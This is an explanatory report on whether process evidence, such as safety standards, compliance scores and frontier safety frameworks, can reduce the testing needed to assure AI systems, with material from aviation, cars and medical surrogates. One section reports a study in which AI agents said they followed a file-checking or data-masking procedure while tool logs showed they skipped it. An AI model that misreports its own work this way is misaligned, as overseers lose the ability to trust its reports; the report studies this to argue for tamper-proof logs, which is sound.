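In practice, the assessor knows only that the earlier systems have not failed yet. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, work through a simplified case that allows for this. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces fault-free software at least 90% of the time. If ten earlier systems each pass 10,000 tests, the doubt falls to 2.1%. Running a million tests on each of the ten lowers it almost no further, but 50 systems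 with 10,000 tests each lower it to 0.05%. The assessor learns more from additional systems than from additional tests because each system is a new trial of the process.

This example assumes that faulty systems fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail only once in a million, the doubt stays almost unchanged at 4.96% after ten systems pass 10,000 tests each, because the tests would probably miss the faults. Evidence about a process is therefore weakest for the rarest failures, which are also the hardest to find by direct testing.

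Process evidence is also worth little if careless developers can produce it as easily as careful ones. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for judging safety arguments that weighs evidence by how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose that 90% of fault-free systems come with full safety documentation, but so do 80% of faulty ones. Seeing the documentation then multiplies the odds that a system is fault-free by 90/80, or 1.125.

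Evidence that multiplies the odds by some factor saves about as many tests as the natural logarithm of that factor, divided by *p*. When the target *p* is 1 in 10,000, a factor of 1.125 saves about 1,200 tests, a factor of 2 saves 6,900, and a factor of 9, which raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 90%, saves 22,000. An assessor can use this to decide whether a piece of evidence is worth collecting, provided someone has measured how often it accompanies good systems and how often it accompanies bad ones.

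### Why neural networks save less

There is rarely good reason to believe that a trained network is fault-free, because nobody can trace its behaviour back to requirements. Exceptions include very small networks that a computer can analyse exactly. No process available today would justify 90% confidence that a large language model will never do anything seriously harmful.

If the network has a small failure rate *e* instead of zero, its chance of completing *n* uses without failure is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so there is no longer a floor above zero. A deployed model receives so many queries that even a first month without failures would be very unlikely, so bootstrapping cannot work in its original form.

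Process evidence might still support a weaker belief, for instance 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *e*. In the worst case, a good network then fails at exactly *e*, and a bad one fails just above the limit *p*. The closer *e* is to *p*, the more tests it takes to tell them apart. The number of clean tests needed is approximately:

0.747 / (*p* − *e*)

The 0.747 is the natural logarithm of 19/9, the factor by which the odds have to grow.

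| What the process evidence justifies | Clean tests needed for 1 in 10,000 | Tests saved | Saving at $168 per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% confidence that the system is fault-free | 7,472 | 22,484 | $3.8 million |
| 80% confidence that it is fault-free | 15,581 | 14,375 | $2.4 million |
| 50% confidence that it is fault-free | 29,443 | 513 | $86,000 |
| 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | about 8,300 | about 21,700 | $3.6 million |
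| 90% confidence in a rate of at most half the target | about 14,900 | about 15,000 | $2.5 million |
| 90% confidence in a rate of at most three quarters of the target | about 29,900 | almost none | about $12,000 |

Process evidence can therefore save a lot of testing on a network if it supports a failure rate well below the target. This is demanding, because to save 21,700 tests of a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs good reason to expect 1 in 100,000. If the evidence supports only a rate equal to the target, no number of failure-free tests will be enough. Zhao and colleagues found the same limit for cars and could not justify any claim stricter than the goal in which the assessor had prior confidence.

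Passing is also harder than the number of tests suggests, because a network with a failure rate above zero can fail one of them. A network that fails at half the target rate has a 47% chance of passing all 14,900 tests. At three quarters of the target rate, the chance of passing all 29,900 tests is about 11%. Fault-free software always passes, so its developer does not face this risk.

After a failure, the conservative method can require far more evidence than the classical one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the cars kill 43 people during testing, and the developer wants to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. RAND's classical method requires 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal. A death would be very unlikely if the cars were as safe as the assessor thought possible, so it counts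 heavily against that belief.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out how an assessor can keep using the method after failures. If the assessor only distinguishes fault-free software from all other software, a single failure reduces the predicted chance of future failure-free operation to zero, regardless of the rest of the record. To avoid that, the assessor needs evidence that the software is probably very reliable even if it is not fault-free. Someone assessing an AI system could usually hope to claim no more than that.

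They also calculated how much a conventional Bayesian analysis relies on details nobody has evidence for. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 uses without failing. In the conventional analysis, the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing and needs 4,602 tests without a failure. In a conservative analysis, the assessor specifies only a few points on that prior distribution, assumes the worst about the rest, and needs between 39,000 and 47,000. If one test fails, the conventional total rises to 9,229 and the conservative total to between 52,000 and 63,000.

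### Adding a simple monitor

An assessor can still save some of the tests by collecting process evidence about a simpler component. Suppose a coding assistant has access to a live server, and a short conventional program blocks any command that would delete data. Reviewers can read that program, trace its rules and perhaps prove that they work, so it could plausibly be fault-free even though the language model isn't.

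Zhao and colleagues explain a result by Littlewood and Rushby for pairs like this. The pair fails only when both components do, and the chance of that on a random use is at most the model's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has a fault. If the model tries to delete data once in 1,000 uses and there is a 10% chance that the monitor is faulty, the chance of data loss is at most 1 in 10,000 per use. This bound holds even if the model and monitor tend to fail on the same inputs, because it is calculated as if a faulty monitor fails every time the model does.

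The assessor will not know either number exactly, but a later result lets them multiply upper limits for the two numbers and add their doubts about each limit. An assessor who is 97.5% sure of each limit can therefore be 95% sure of the product. Testing the model to 1 in 1,000 with 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 clean runs, compared with 29,956 to reach 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence by testing alone.

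The saving is available only when simple rules can recognise the failure. A simple rule can block a delete command, but it can't determine whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby note that monitors in self-driving cars also often need machine learning to detect other vehicles. Such a monitor would be hard to certify as fault-free, for the same reasons as the network it monitors.

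### New versions and different conditions

Developers update AI systems often, so an assessor would like tests of one version to count towards the next. Zhao and colleagues calculated when they can. Suppose the old version has just passed the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. By the same formula, with a target of 1 in 10,000, an AI system whose predecessor passed 7,472 tests would need about 2,000 more tests at 99% certainty and 19,000 more at 80%.

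If an assessor is 80% confident that nothing has become worse, starting again with fresh process evidence that justified 90% confidence in the new version would take fewer tests. But the assessor can't assume such evidence exists just because it existed for the old version. For a retrained network, even 99% confidence that nothing has become worse would be hard to justify.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this approach to cars that move to a new operating area. In its example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car met its engineering goal in the old area, and the car then completes 200 clean test scenarios in the new one. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to only about 90%. Further testing in the old area would hardly help, because the assessor's beliefs about the two areas limit how much it can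 raise that confidence.

An overall failure rate can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that assuming a single rate and independent trials is rarely adequate for machine learning, because a camera system that works well in clear weather may fail in heavy rain. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as windy nights with rain, and estimates each one separately. They applied it to a network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single estimate had hidden.

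Estimating the failure rate separately for each situation takes more tests. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, make eight situations. If an assessor divides 29,956 failure-free tests equally among them, each situation gets about 3,745, which supports a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 1,250. Evidence that a developer trained and checked the network in every situation could help most here, because the assessor will rarely be able to test them all thoroughly.

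The records may also lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. It can intervene for no reason or miss a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, the assessor has to guess which of these mistakes it made. They found that even an assessor who tries to interpret such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. AI evaluations could have the same problem if they record that an agent failed a task but not whether it gave up or deleted the user's files.

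### When process evidence pays for itself

The tests saved are not all profit. Someone has to pay for compliance, and someone has to check that the process measure predicts failures, which is the validation that turns it into a validated surrogate. If an assessor will use the measure on *N* systems, it pays for itself when:

*N* × (tests saved per system × cost per test − extra cost of compliance per system) > cost of validation

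Only the extra cost of compliance counts, since a developer may already follow most of the process for other reasons.

Suppose compliance adds $1 million to the cost of each system, and validation means running the full 29,956 tests on 20 systems at $168 per test, which costs about $101 million. If the evidence justifies 90% confidence that each system is fault-free, it saves $3.8 million in tests per system, or $2.8 million after subtracting the cost of compliance. Recovering the cost of validation would then take 37 systems. If the evidence supports only a failure rate of half the target, it would take 67 systems. At three quarters of the target, the tests saved are worth far less than the cost of compliance, so each additional system increases the loss.

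The price of each test matters just as much. If generating and grading a chatbot reply costs a cent, 22,484 fewer replies save $225. Even at a target of one failure in a million, the saving is only about $22,500, which would hardly pay for an audit of the developer's records. Process evidence is much more attractive when each test is a long agent task or needs an expert to grade it. If each run takes ten minutes to review, 22,484 fewer runs save about 3,700 hours.

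New versions can count towards *N*, so a developer with monthly releases could reach 37 in about three years. But if the developer changes its training methods before then, the relationship between process and failures may no longer hold, and the assessor would have to validate the measure again.

The rule counts only the money saved on tests. A good process may also prevent failures, and that benefit could justify the process even if the assessor still had to run every test.

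### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

For frontier models, the most capable AI models, an assessor may have to get the prior confidence from a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers in other fields can justify a claim about probability by following a standard such as DO-178C. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

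Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a safety case arguing that a model is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Even the 90% confidence in the worked example would require about 98.5% for each. They expect a complete safety case to be harder still, although independent arguments for the same conclusion could make it easier.

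Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more consistent way to estimate the individual probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing the others' answers, but with language models as the panel. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, particularly if the models learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. Overall, Barrett and colleagues think that reliable numbers are very difficult to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case by drawing attention to its weakest parts.

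Other recent work is even more cautious about numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company named RobotCorp. The case builds on an argument from Google DeepMind that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and the paper finds it too immature for any figures on confidence or remaining doubt. The paper also cites a 2026 analysis that found the test results only weakly supported the claims that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current quantitative methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

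In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against assigning numerical values to the weight of evidence in most cases. They prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, and recommend searching hard for reasons the argument might be wrong. They still find it useful to try a range of probabilities to see how much the conclusion changes. In the worked example, reducing the prior confidence from 90% to 80% more than doubles the number of tests, from 7,472 to 15,581. An assessor who can say only that confidence is "high" can't tell which number applies, and should plan for the larger one.

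## Choosing a process measure for an AI system and checking that it was followed

A useful process measure needs a plausible way of preventing failures and a record that a careless developer would find hard to produce.

### Six candidate measures

The coding assistant from the earlier example, which has access to a live server, could delete a user's data. The measures below are ordered roughly by how directly they influence that failure, from most to least.

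Controls on training data change the model itself. A developer can remove examples in which an agent deletes files without asking, correct wrong labels and add examples of rare conditions. The record is a version history that lists where each batch of data came from, which filters ran and how much they removed. It should also identify the exact version of the data used to train the released model. An assessor can check the record by searching a random sample of the data for examples that the filters should have caught.

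In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and decide how to prevent each one. This lowers risk when it leads them to change the design, for instance by adding a simple program that blocks delete commands. They record the analysis in a log that links each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. Dated design changes are the most convincing evidence that they followed the process, because anyone can write a list of hazards after the work is finished.

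A release gate is a rule that a model is not released if it exceeds some limit in testing. It keeps bad versions away from users and gives developers a reason to fix them. The record should show that the developer set the limit before running the test, and what happened after the test. If a gate has never stopped a release, the models may all have been good, or the limit may be too loose.

The release gate depends on keeping training data separate from test data, although the separation does not itself improve the model. A network can do well on examples it has already seen without handling new ones. Reusing one test set can also inflate the results. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that each fail on 1% of uses, tests them all on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best. If their failures are unrelated, the chosen version will show about five failures on average instead of ten, so it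 will look twice as reliable as it is. The evidence that this measure was followed is a log of every use of the test set and the results of a search for duplicates between the two sets.

Incident handling begins after release, so it can't prevent the first failure of a given kind, but it can prevent later ones. The record lists each incident, the time taken to fix it, and the test added to catch a recurrence. A short list is hard to interpret, because it could mean a reliable system or poor reporting.

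Management systems assign responsibilities, train staff and schedule reviews. They reduce failures only by making people carry out the other measures properly, for example by giving someone the authority to stop a release when a deadline is close. Their records are mostly policies, minutes and certificates, which a company can produce without changing the model.

### Standards for aircraft and cars

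EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, noted in a 2026 paper that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, so the methods of DO-178C do not carry over directly. The agency's alternative is learning assurance, evidence that developers managed the data, training and verification properly.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process that EASA worked out with Daedalean, a Swiss company building flight software. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. For machine learning the V becomes a W:

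1. Engineers set the requirements, then collect and label data to match them.
2. Before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate types of model and the method for selecting among them.
3. They train models and select one, without touching the test data.
4. They evaluate that model on the test data and study its failures, which feed into the safety assessment.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its accuracy.
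6. An independent check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data represent the required conditions. The team then verifies the whole system against its requirements.

The process therefore covers two of the candidate measures in detail, data controls and separation of test data. Cima and colleagues let a team try several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because of the selection effect described above.

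Their report is not binding. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to write the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that how much evidence EASA would demand depends on how much authority the AI has and how much its failure would affect safety.

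The industry's standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft still to address. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once deployed. It leaves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to a later edition, although developers use it to train most chatbots and agents. The draft also stops at level C, so developers could not use it for a network whose failure might bring down an aircraft. Even the people writing the process standard are therefore unwilling to rely on it for the worst failures.

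In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars, as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The specification extends two existing car safety standards, one on faults in electronics and the other on hazards that arise when a system has no fault but performs inadequately. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system on the road. It does not set a single failure rate for all AI components.

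### Management standards and the EU's rules

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can get a certificate that covers its management system, but not the failure rate of any model. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office did not consider the standard fully aligned with the AI Act.

European standards bodies therefore wrote their own. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a quality-management standard for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It covers governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. Providers who follow it now get a presumption of conformity, meaning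 regulators assume they meet the matching legal requirements. The companion standard on risk management was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment.

Few providers need the presumption yet, because an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the new deadline for uses such as hiring and policing is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

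The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice. Companies that sign it must give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the code's commitments, which requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The company must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These are all management measures, so any effect on failures is indirect.

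### Activities and measured results

Some of these rules prescribe an activity, such as "Someone independent must check the training data", while others require a measured result, such as "The network must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 aircraft in a test on unseen images". EN 18286 and the code's rules on responsibility mainly prescribe activities. The draft aviation standard does both, and its committee describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds.

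A measured result provides more information about the particular system than activities do, but it is a form of direct testing. An assessor who uses 5,000 clean tests from a release gate to justify 90% prior confidence can't also count them towards the 7,472 needed afterwards. Using activities as the process measure avoids this double counting. Activities can also help with failures too rare to appear in any feasible test, provided someone has established that the activities reduce such failures.

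### Scoring the frontier safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, following commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention it and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Promising that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" it.

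Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found anywhere for each criterion would score 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard to write a release gate with a measured limit. Almost none committed to looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

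The ranking depends on the weights. Anthropic leads because it scored 49% for governance, while OpenAI scored 35%. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. An assessor who thinks governance affects failures only indirectly might prefer that ranking, and the scores can't be used to determine which ranking is better.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and did not check whether companies kept their promises. They note that xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the promised document reporting its evaluation results. They also did not judge whether the processes were good. A company can get full marks for having a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch anything. They suggest that moving from the median score to 54% could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". An assessor who wants to run fewer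 tests needs evidence for that assumption.

### Interviews and a maturity matrix

Outside assessors can learn more about actual practice by interviewing the people who did the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for doing this, built at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor interviews people ranging from executives to end users, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a grid called a maturity matrix. Each topic has one row for the process and another for its outcome, and the assessor rates each row as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

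The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The others mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. The separate grade for poor access is a good idea because missing records might otherwise be mistaken for an average process.

The team tried the prototype on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The interviews revealed problems with both tools. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and the company never deployed it. An end user of the housing tool had no way to find out how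 its recommendations affected people.

These findings about two projects are useful, but they don't show that a higher grade means fewer failures. The team did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to assess outcomes in either pilot. The team says that the framework does not try to establish a causal link between process and outcomes, and that doing so would take long studies across many fields. Six outside experts reviewed the prototype after a ten-minute presentation and were mostly positive. One found it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

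### How compliance scores mislead

The most familiar problem is paperwork without substance. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assurance for performative compliance, going through the motions to look responsible. An assessor can make this harder by preferring records that the work generates automatically, such as a dataset's history, over documents written for the assessor.

Assessors also disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored written commitments, while the other ratings also counted things like safety research. That explanation is fair, but it means "safety score" refers to different things, and an assessor has to know which of them, if any, predicts failures.

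Even assessors using the same criteria may disagree, so somebody should have two of them score the same systems independently. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If each assessor passes 90% of systems at random, they will agree 82% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In this example, two assessors who agree on 85% of systems have a kappa of only 0.17. A score that depends this heavily on the assessor can't predict failures well.

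A process measure can also stop working once companies benefit from meeting it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones log every use of their test data. Seeing the log then multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 4. If good systems come only from careful developers, the log reduces the number of tests needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by about 13,900. Now suppose regulators begin to reward the log, and 95% of careful developers and 76% of careless ones keep it. The factor drops to 1.25 and the reduction to about 2,200 tests, even though more developers keep the log. An assessor therefore has to keep measuring how well a process measure separates good systems from bad ones, particularly after it becomes a condition for approval.

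### When AI agents do the development work

AI agents now do much of the work of building AI systems, so an assessor may be relying on an agent's own report that it followed a procedure. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared such reports with logs of the tools the agents used in 2,031 sessions across 13 experiments. In the basic task, a model had to check 50 files by opening each one separately, although it also had a tool that could process them in a batch. The compliance gap is the rate at which the model agreed to the procedure minus the rate at which the log showed that it had complied.

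Each of six models did the task ten times under each of four wordings. The table gives the compliance rates from the logs.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Check these files" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request from a senior auditor | 31% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 10% | 62% |
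| Deadline tomorrow | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 30% | 48% |
| "Do NOT batch read" | 100% | 100% | 93% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The paper's headline result is a row of 0% compliance rates, which come from the prompt with the vaguest wording. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but followed it in none. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. In another experiment, a single correction during the session was enough to get compliance in all 30 cases. Taking away the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, which is less surprising because it removed the shortcut.

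Compliance also varied greatly between tasks. When instructed to record a reason for each decision, the models did so 97% of the time. They followed the instruction to find and mask personal information before analysing a file only 4% of the time, even though this task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Masking is a protective step that adds nothing visible to the answer. These results should worry anyone who relies on written records, because an AI developer's agents could leave excellent documentation of a process they had largely skipped.

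Shin also tested whether people could detect compliance from the text alone. Nine non-expert volunteers read the models' replies without the logs. Their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure, though this is a different mistake from believing a false claim. Their kappa was 0.13. Language models given the same text averaged 40% to 53% correct, against about 33% for guessing. Scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate on a simpler two-way version of the question.

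The paper argues from a theorem that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The theorem shows that some other model could earn the same reward while following procedures better. This is a reason to expect gaps, but it does not make them inevitable, and the 97% result shows that models sometimes comply anyway. Shin worked alone, and the models were several generations old by the end of 2026, so the percentages probably do not apply to current agents, although the case for checking logs does not depend on the exact figures.

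The logs should come from the software that runs the tools, and the agents should not be able to edit them. An assessor can then sample the logs using the same formula as for direct tests. If 59 randomly chosen sessions contain no violation, the assessor has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all sessions contain one. Sampling suits steps where an occasional lapse does little harm. For a step such as keeping test data out of training, one violation can invalidate the evaluation, so a program should search every log.

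## Testing whether a process measure predicts risk

Even a log that nobody can edit records only what the developers did. Before an assessor can use it in place of tests, someone has to show that systems built that way fail less often. Medicine has the best-developed methods for checking whether a substitute measure, called a surrogate, predicts the real outcome, partly because doctors have several times relied on surrogates that proved misleading.

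### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

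According to the final count in Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

Other surrogates have failed in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but that these people had more fractures.

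*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains how this can happen. The surrogate may occur alongside the outcome without causing it, or it may lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. The treatment may also cause harm through a path that doesn't involve the surrogate.

All of this could happen with process compliance. Careful developers may keep good records and also build good systems, without the records making the systems any better. Cleaner training data may stop a coding assistant from copying bad habits, but not from misreading an instruction. A filter that removes examples of dangerous commands could make the model worse at recognising them.

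### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. If researchers test whether a treatment affects the surrogate, that should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions that researchers usually check. For a safety standard and a compliance score, they would be:

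1. Developers who adopt the standard build systems that fail less often.
2. Developers who adopt the standard get higher compliance scores.
3. Systems with higher scores fail less often.
4. Among systems with the same score, it makes no further difference whether the developer adopted the standard.

The last condition can be written as:

P(failure | score, adoption) = P(failure | score)

Suppose that systems scoring 80 fail on 2 in 10,000 uses when the developer has not adopted the standard. If adopters' systems with the same score also fail on 2 in 10,000, the score reflects the standard's whole effect. If they fail on only 1 in 10,000, the standard also prevents failures in a way the score doesn't measure. If they fail on 4 in 10,000, the standard does harm that the score doesn't measure, as the drugs in CAST did.

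*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because hardly any surrogate captures everything a treatment does. But a surrogate can easily appear to meet it, because researchers usually check by looking for a statistically significant difference, and a small study will often find none even when the difference is large.

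The first condition matters more to an assessor who hopes to avoid testing. Checking it requires measuring failure rates for developers who adopted the standard and for those who did not.

### Evidence from many trials

Later methods measure how well the surrogate predicts the outcome, rather than giving a yes or no. Weir and Taylor distinguish two kinds of prediction. The first is within a trial, where patients with better surrogate values may have better outcomes. The second is across trials, where treatments that improve the surrogate more may also improve the outcome more. Advice to NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, is that the first kind is not enough, particularly when the evidence comes from a single trial.

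An assessor who studies only one developer has the same problem. Suppose developer A raises its compliance score from 60 to 70 while its failure rate falls from 2 to 1 in 10,000. Developer B raises its score from 80 to 90 while its failure rate falls from 8 to 4 in 10,000. An assessor who looked at either developer alone might conclude that compliance reduces failures. But B's system with a score of 80 fails eight times as often as A's with a score of 70, so an assessor who compared them by score would choose the worse system. Either developer's failure rate could also have fallen for another reason, such as a better model or more experienced staff.

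It would be more convincing to watch many developers change their level of compliance, and to measure both changes each time:

change in failure rate = α + β × change in score + error

Weir and Taylor describe a model of this form for drug trials. For a useful process measure, β should be negative, so that higher scores bring fewer failures, and α should be close to zero, so that no change in the score means no change in failures. The error should also be small, because a large error makes it harder for an assessor to predict the next developer's failure rate. Suppose each extra point cuts the failure rate by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the prediction for a new developer could be wrong by up to 18 percentage points. If the score then improved by less than 15 points, failures might not fall at all. Statisticians call this 15-point minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

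Weir and Taylor also describe a widely used ranking of the evidence for a surrogate. The last column applies it to process measures.

| Level of evidence | In medicine | For a process measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (weakest) | There is a plausible biological mechanism | There is a plausible way for the process to prevent failures |
| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values do better | Systems with higher scores fail less often |
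| 1 (strongest) | Across randomised trials, treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome | Across developers who adopt the process at random, higher scores bring lower failure rates |

Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, rates a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its correlation with the outcome is at least 0.85 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). American drug regulators have accepted much weaker evidence. A review that Weir and Taylor cite covered 194 cancer drug authorisations based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. It found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them, and a correlation of 0.85 or more for only 5%. Surrogates can also exaggerate benefits. In another comparison, trials that used them reported effects 28% to 48% larger than trials that measured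 patient outcomes directly.

Even the best evidence applies only to cases like those studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the results of CAST too broadly, to kinds of heart disease the trial did not study. Similarly, a process measure that predicts failures in chatbots may not predict them in agents trained by a different method.

### Planning a study of a safety standard

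Software engineers have known for decades that they lack this kind of evidence. In 2014, Graydon and Holloway of NASA organised a workshop on how to get it for standards such as DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. In their report, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they argue that accepting software because it conforms to an unproven standard is an experiment, in which people find out later whether the software was safe. Unless someone plans what data to collect, even a long experiment may not show whether the standard works.

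Their account can be turned into a procedure with four choices. Suppose, for example, that a regulator wants to study a standard for coding assistants' training data.

**Define what it means for the standard to work.** Workshop participants suggested four meanings:

- It limits the uncertainty about how safely the software will behave. This is the most relevant meaning for a decision about release, but Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any standard achieves it.
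- It prevents particular mistakes, such as training on examples in which an agent deletes files without asking. Researchers can check this more easily, but the list of mistakes comes from past systems and may not fit new ones.
- It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out. If so, the score may not distinguish between the developers who remain.
- It gives certifiers the power to demand changes. In that case the benefit depends on the certifiers' judgement, and the same standard could fail under weaker ones.

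An assessor who wants to run fewer tests needs the standard to work in the first sense. A standard may be well worth having because developers learn good habits from it, but the assessor can't use that to work out how many tests to leave out.

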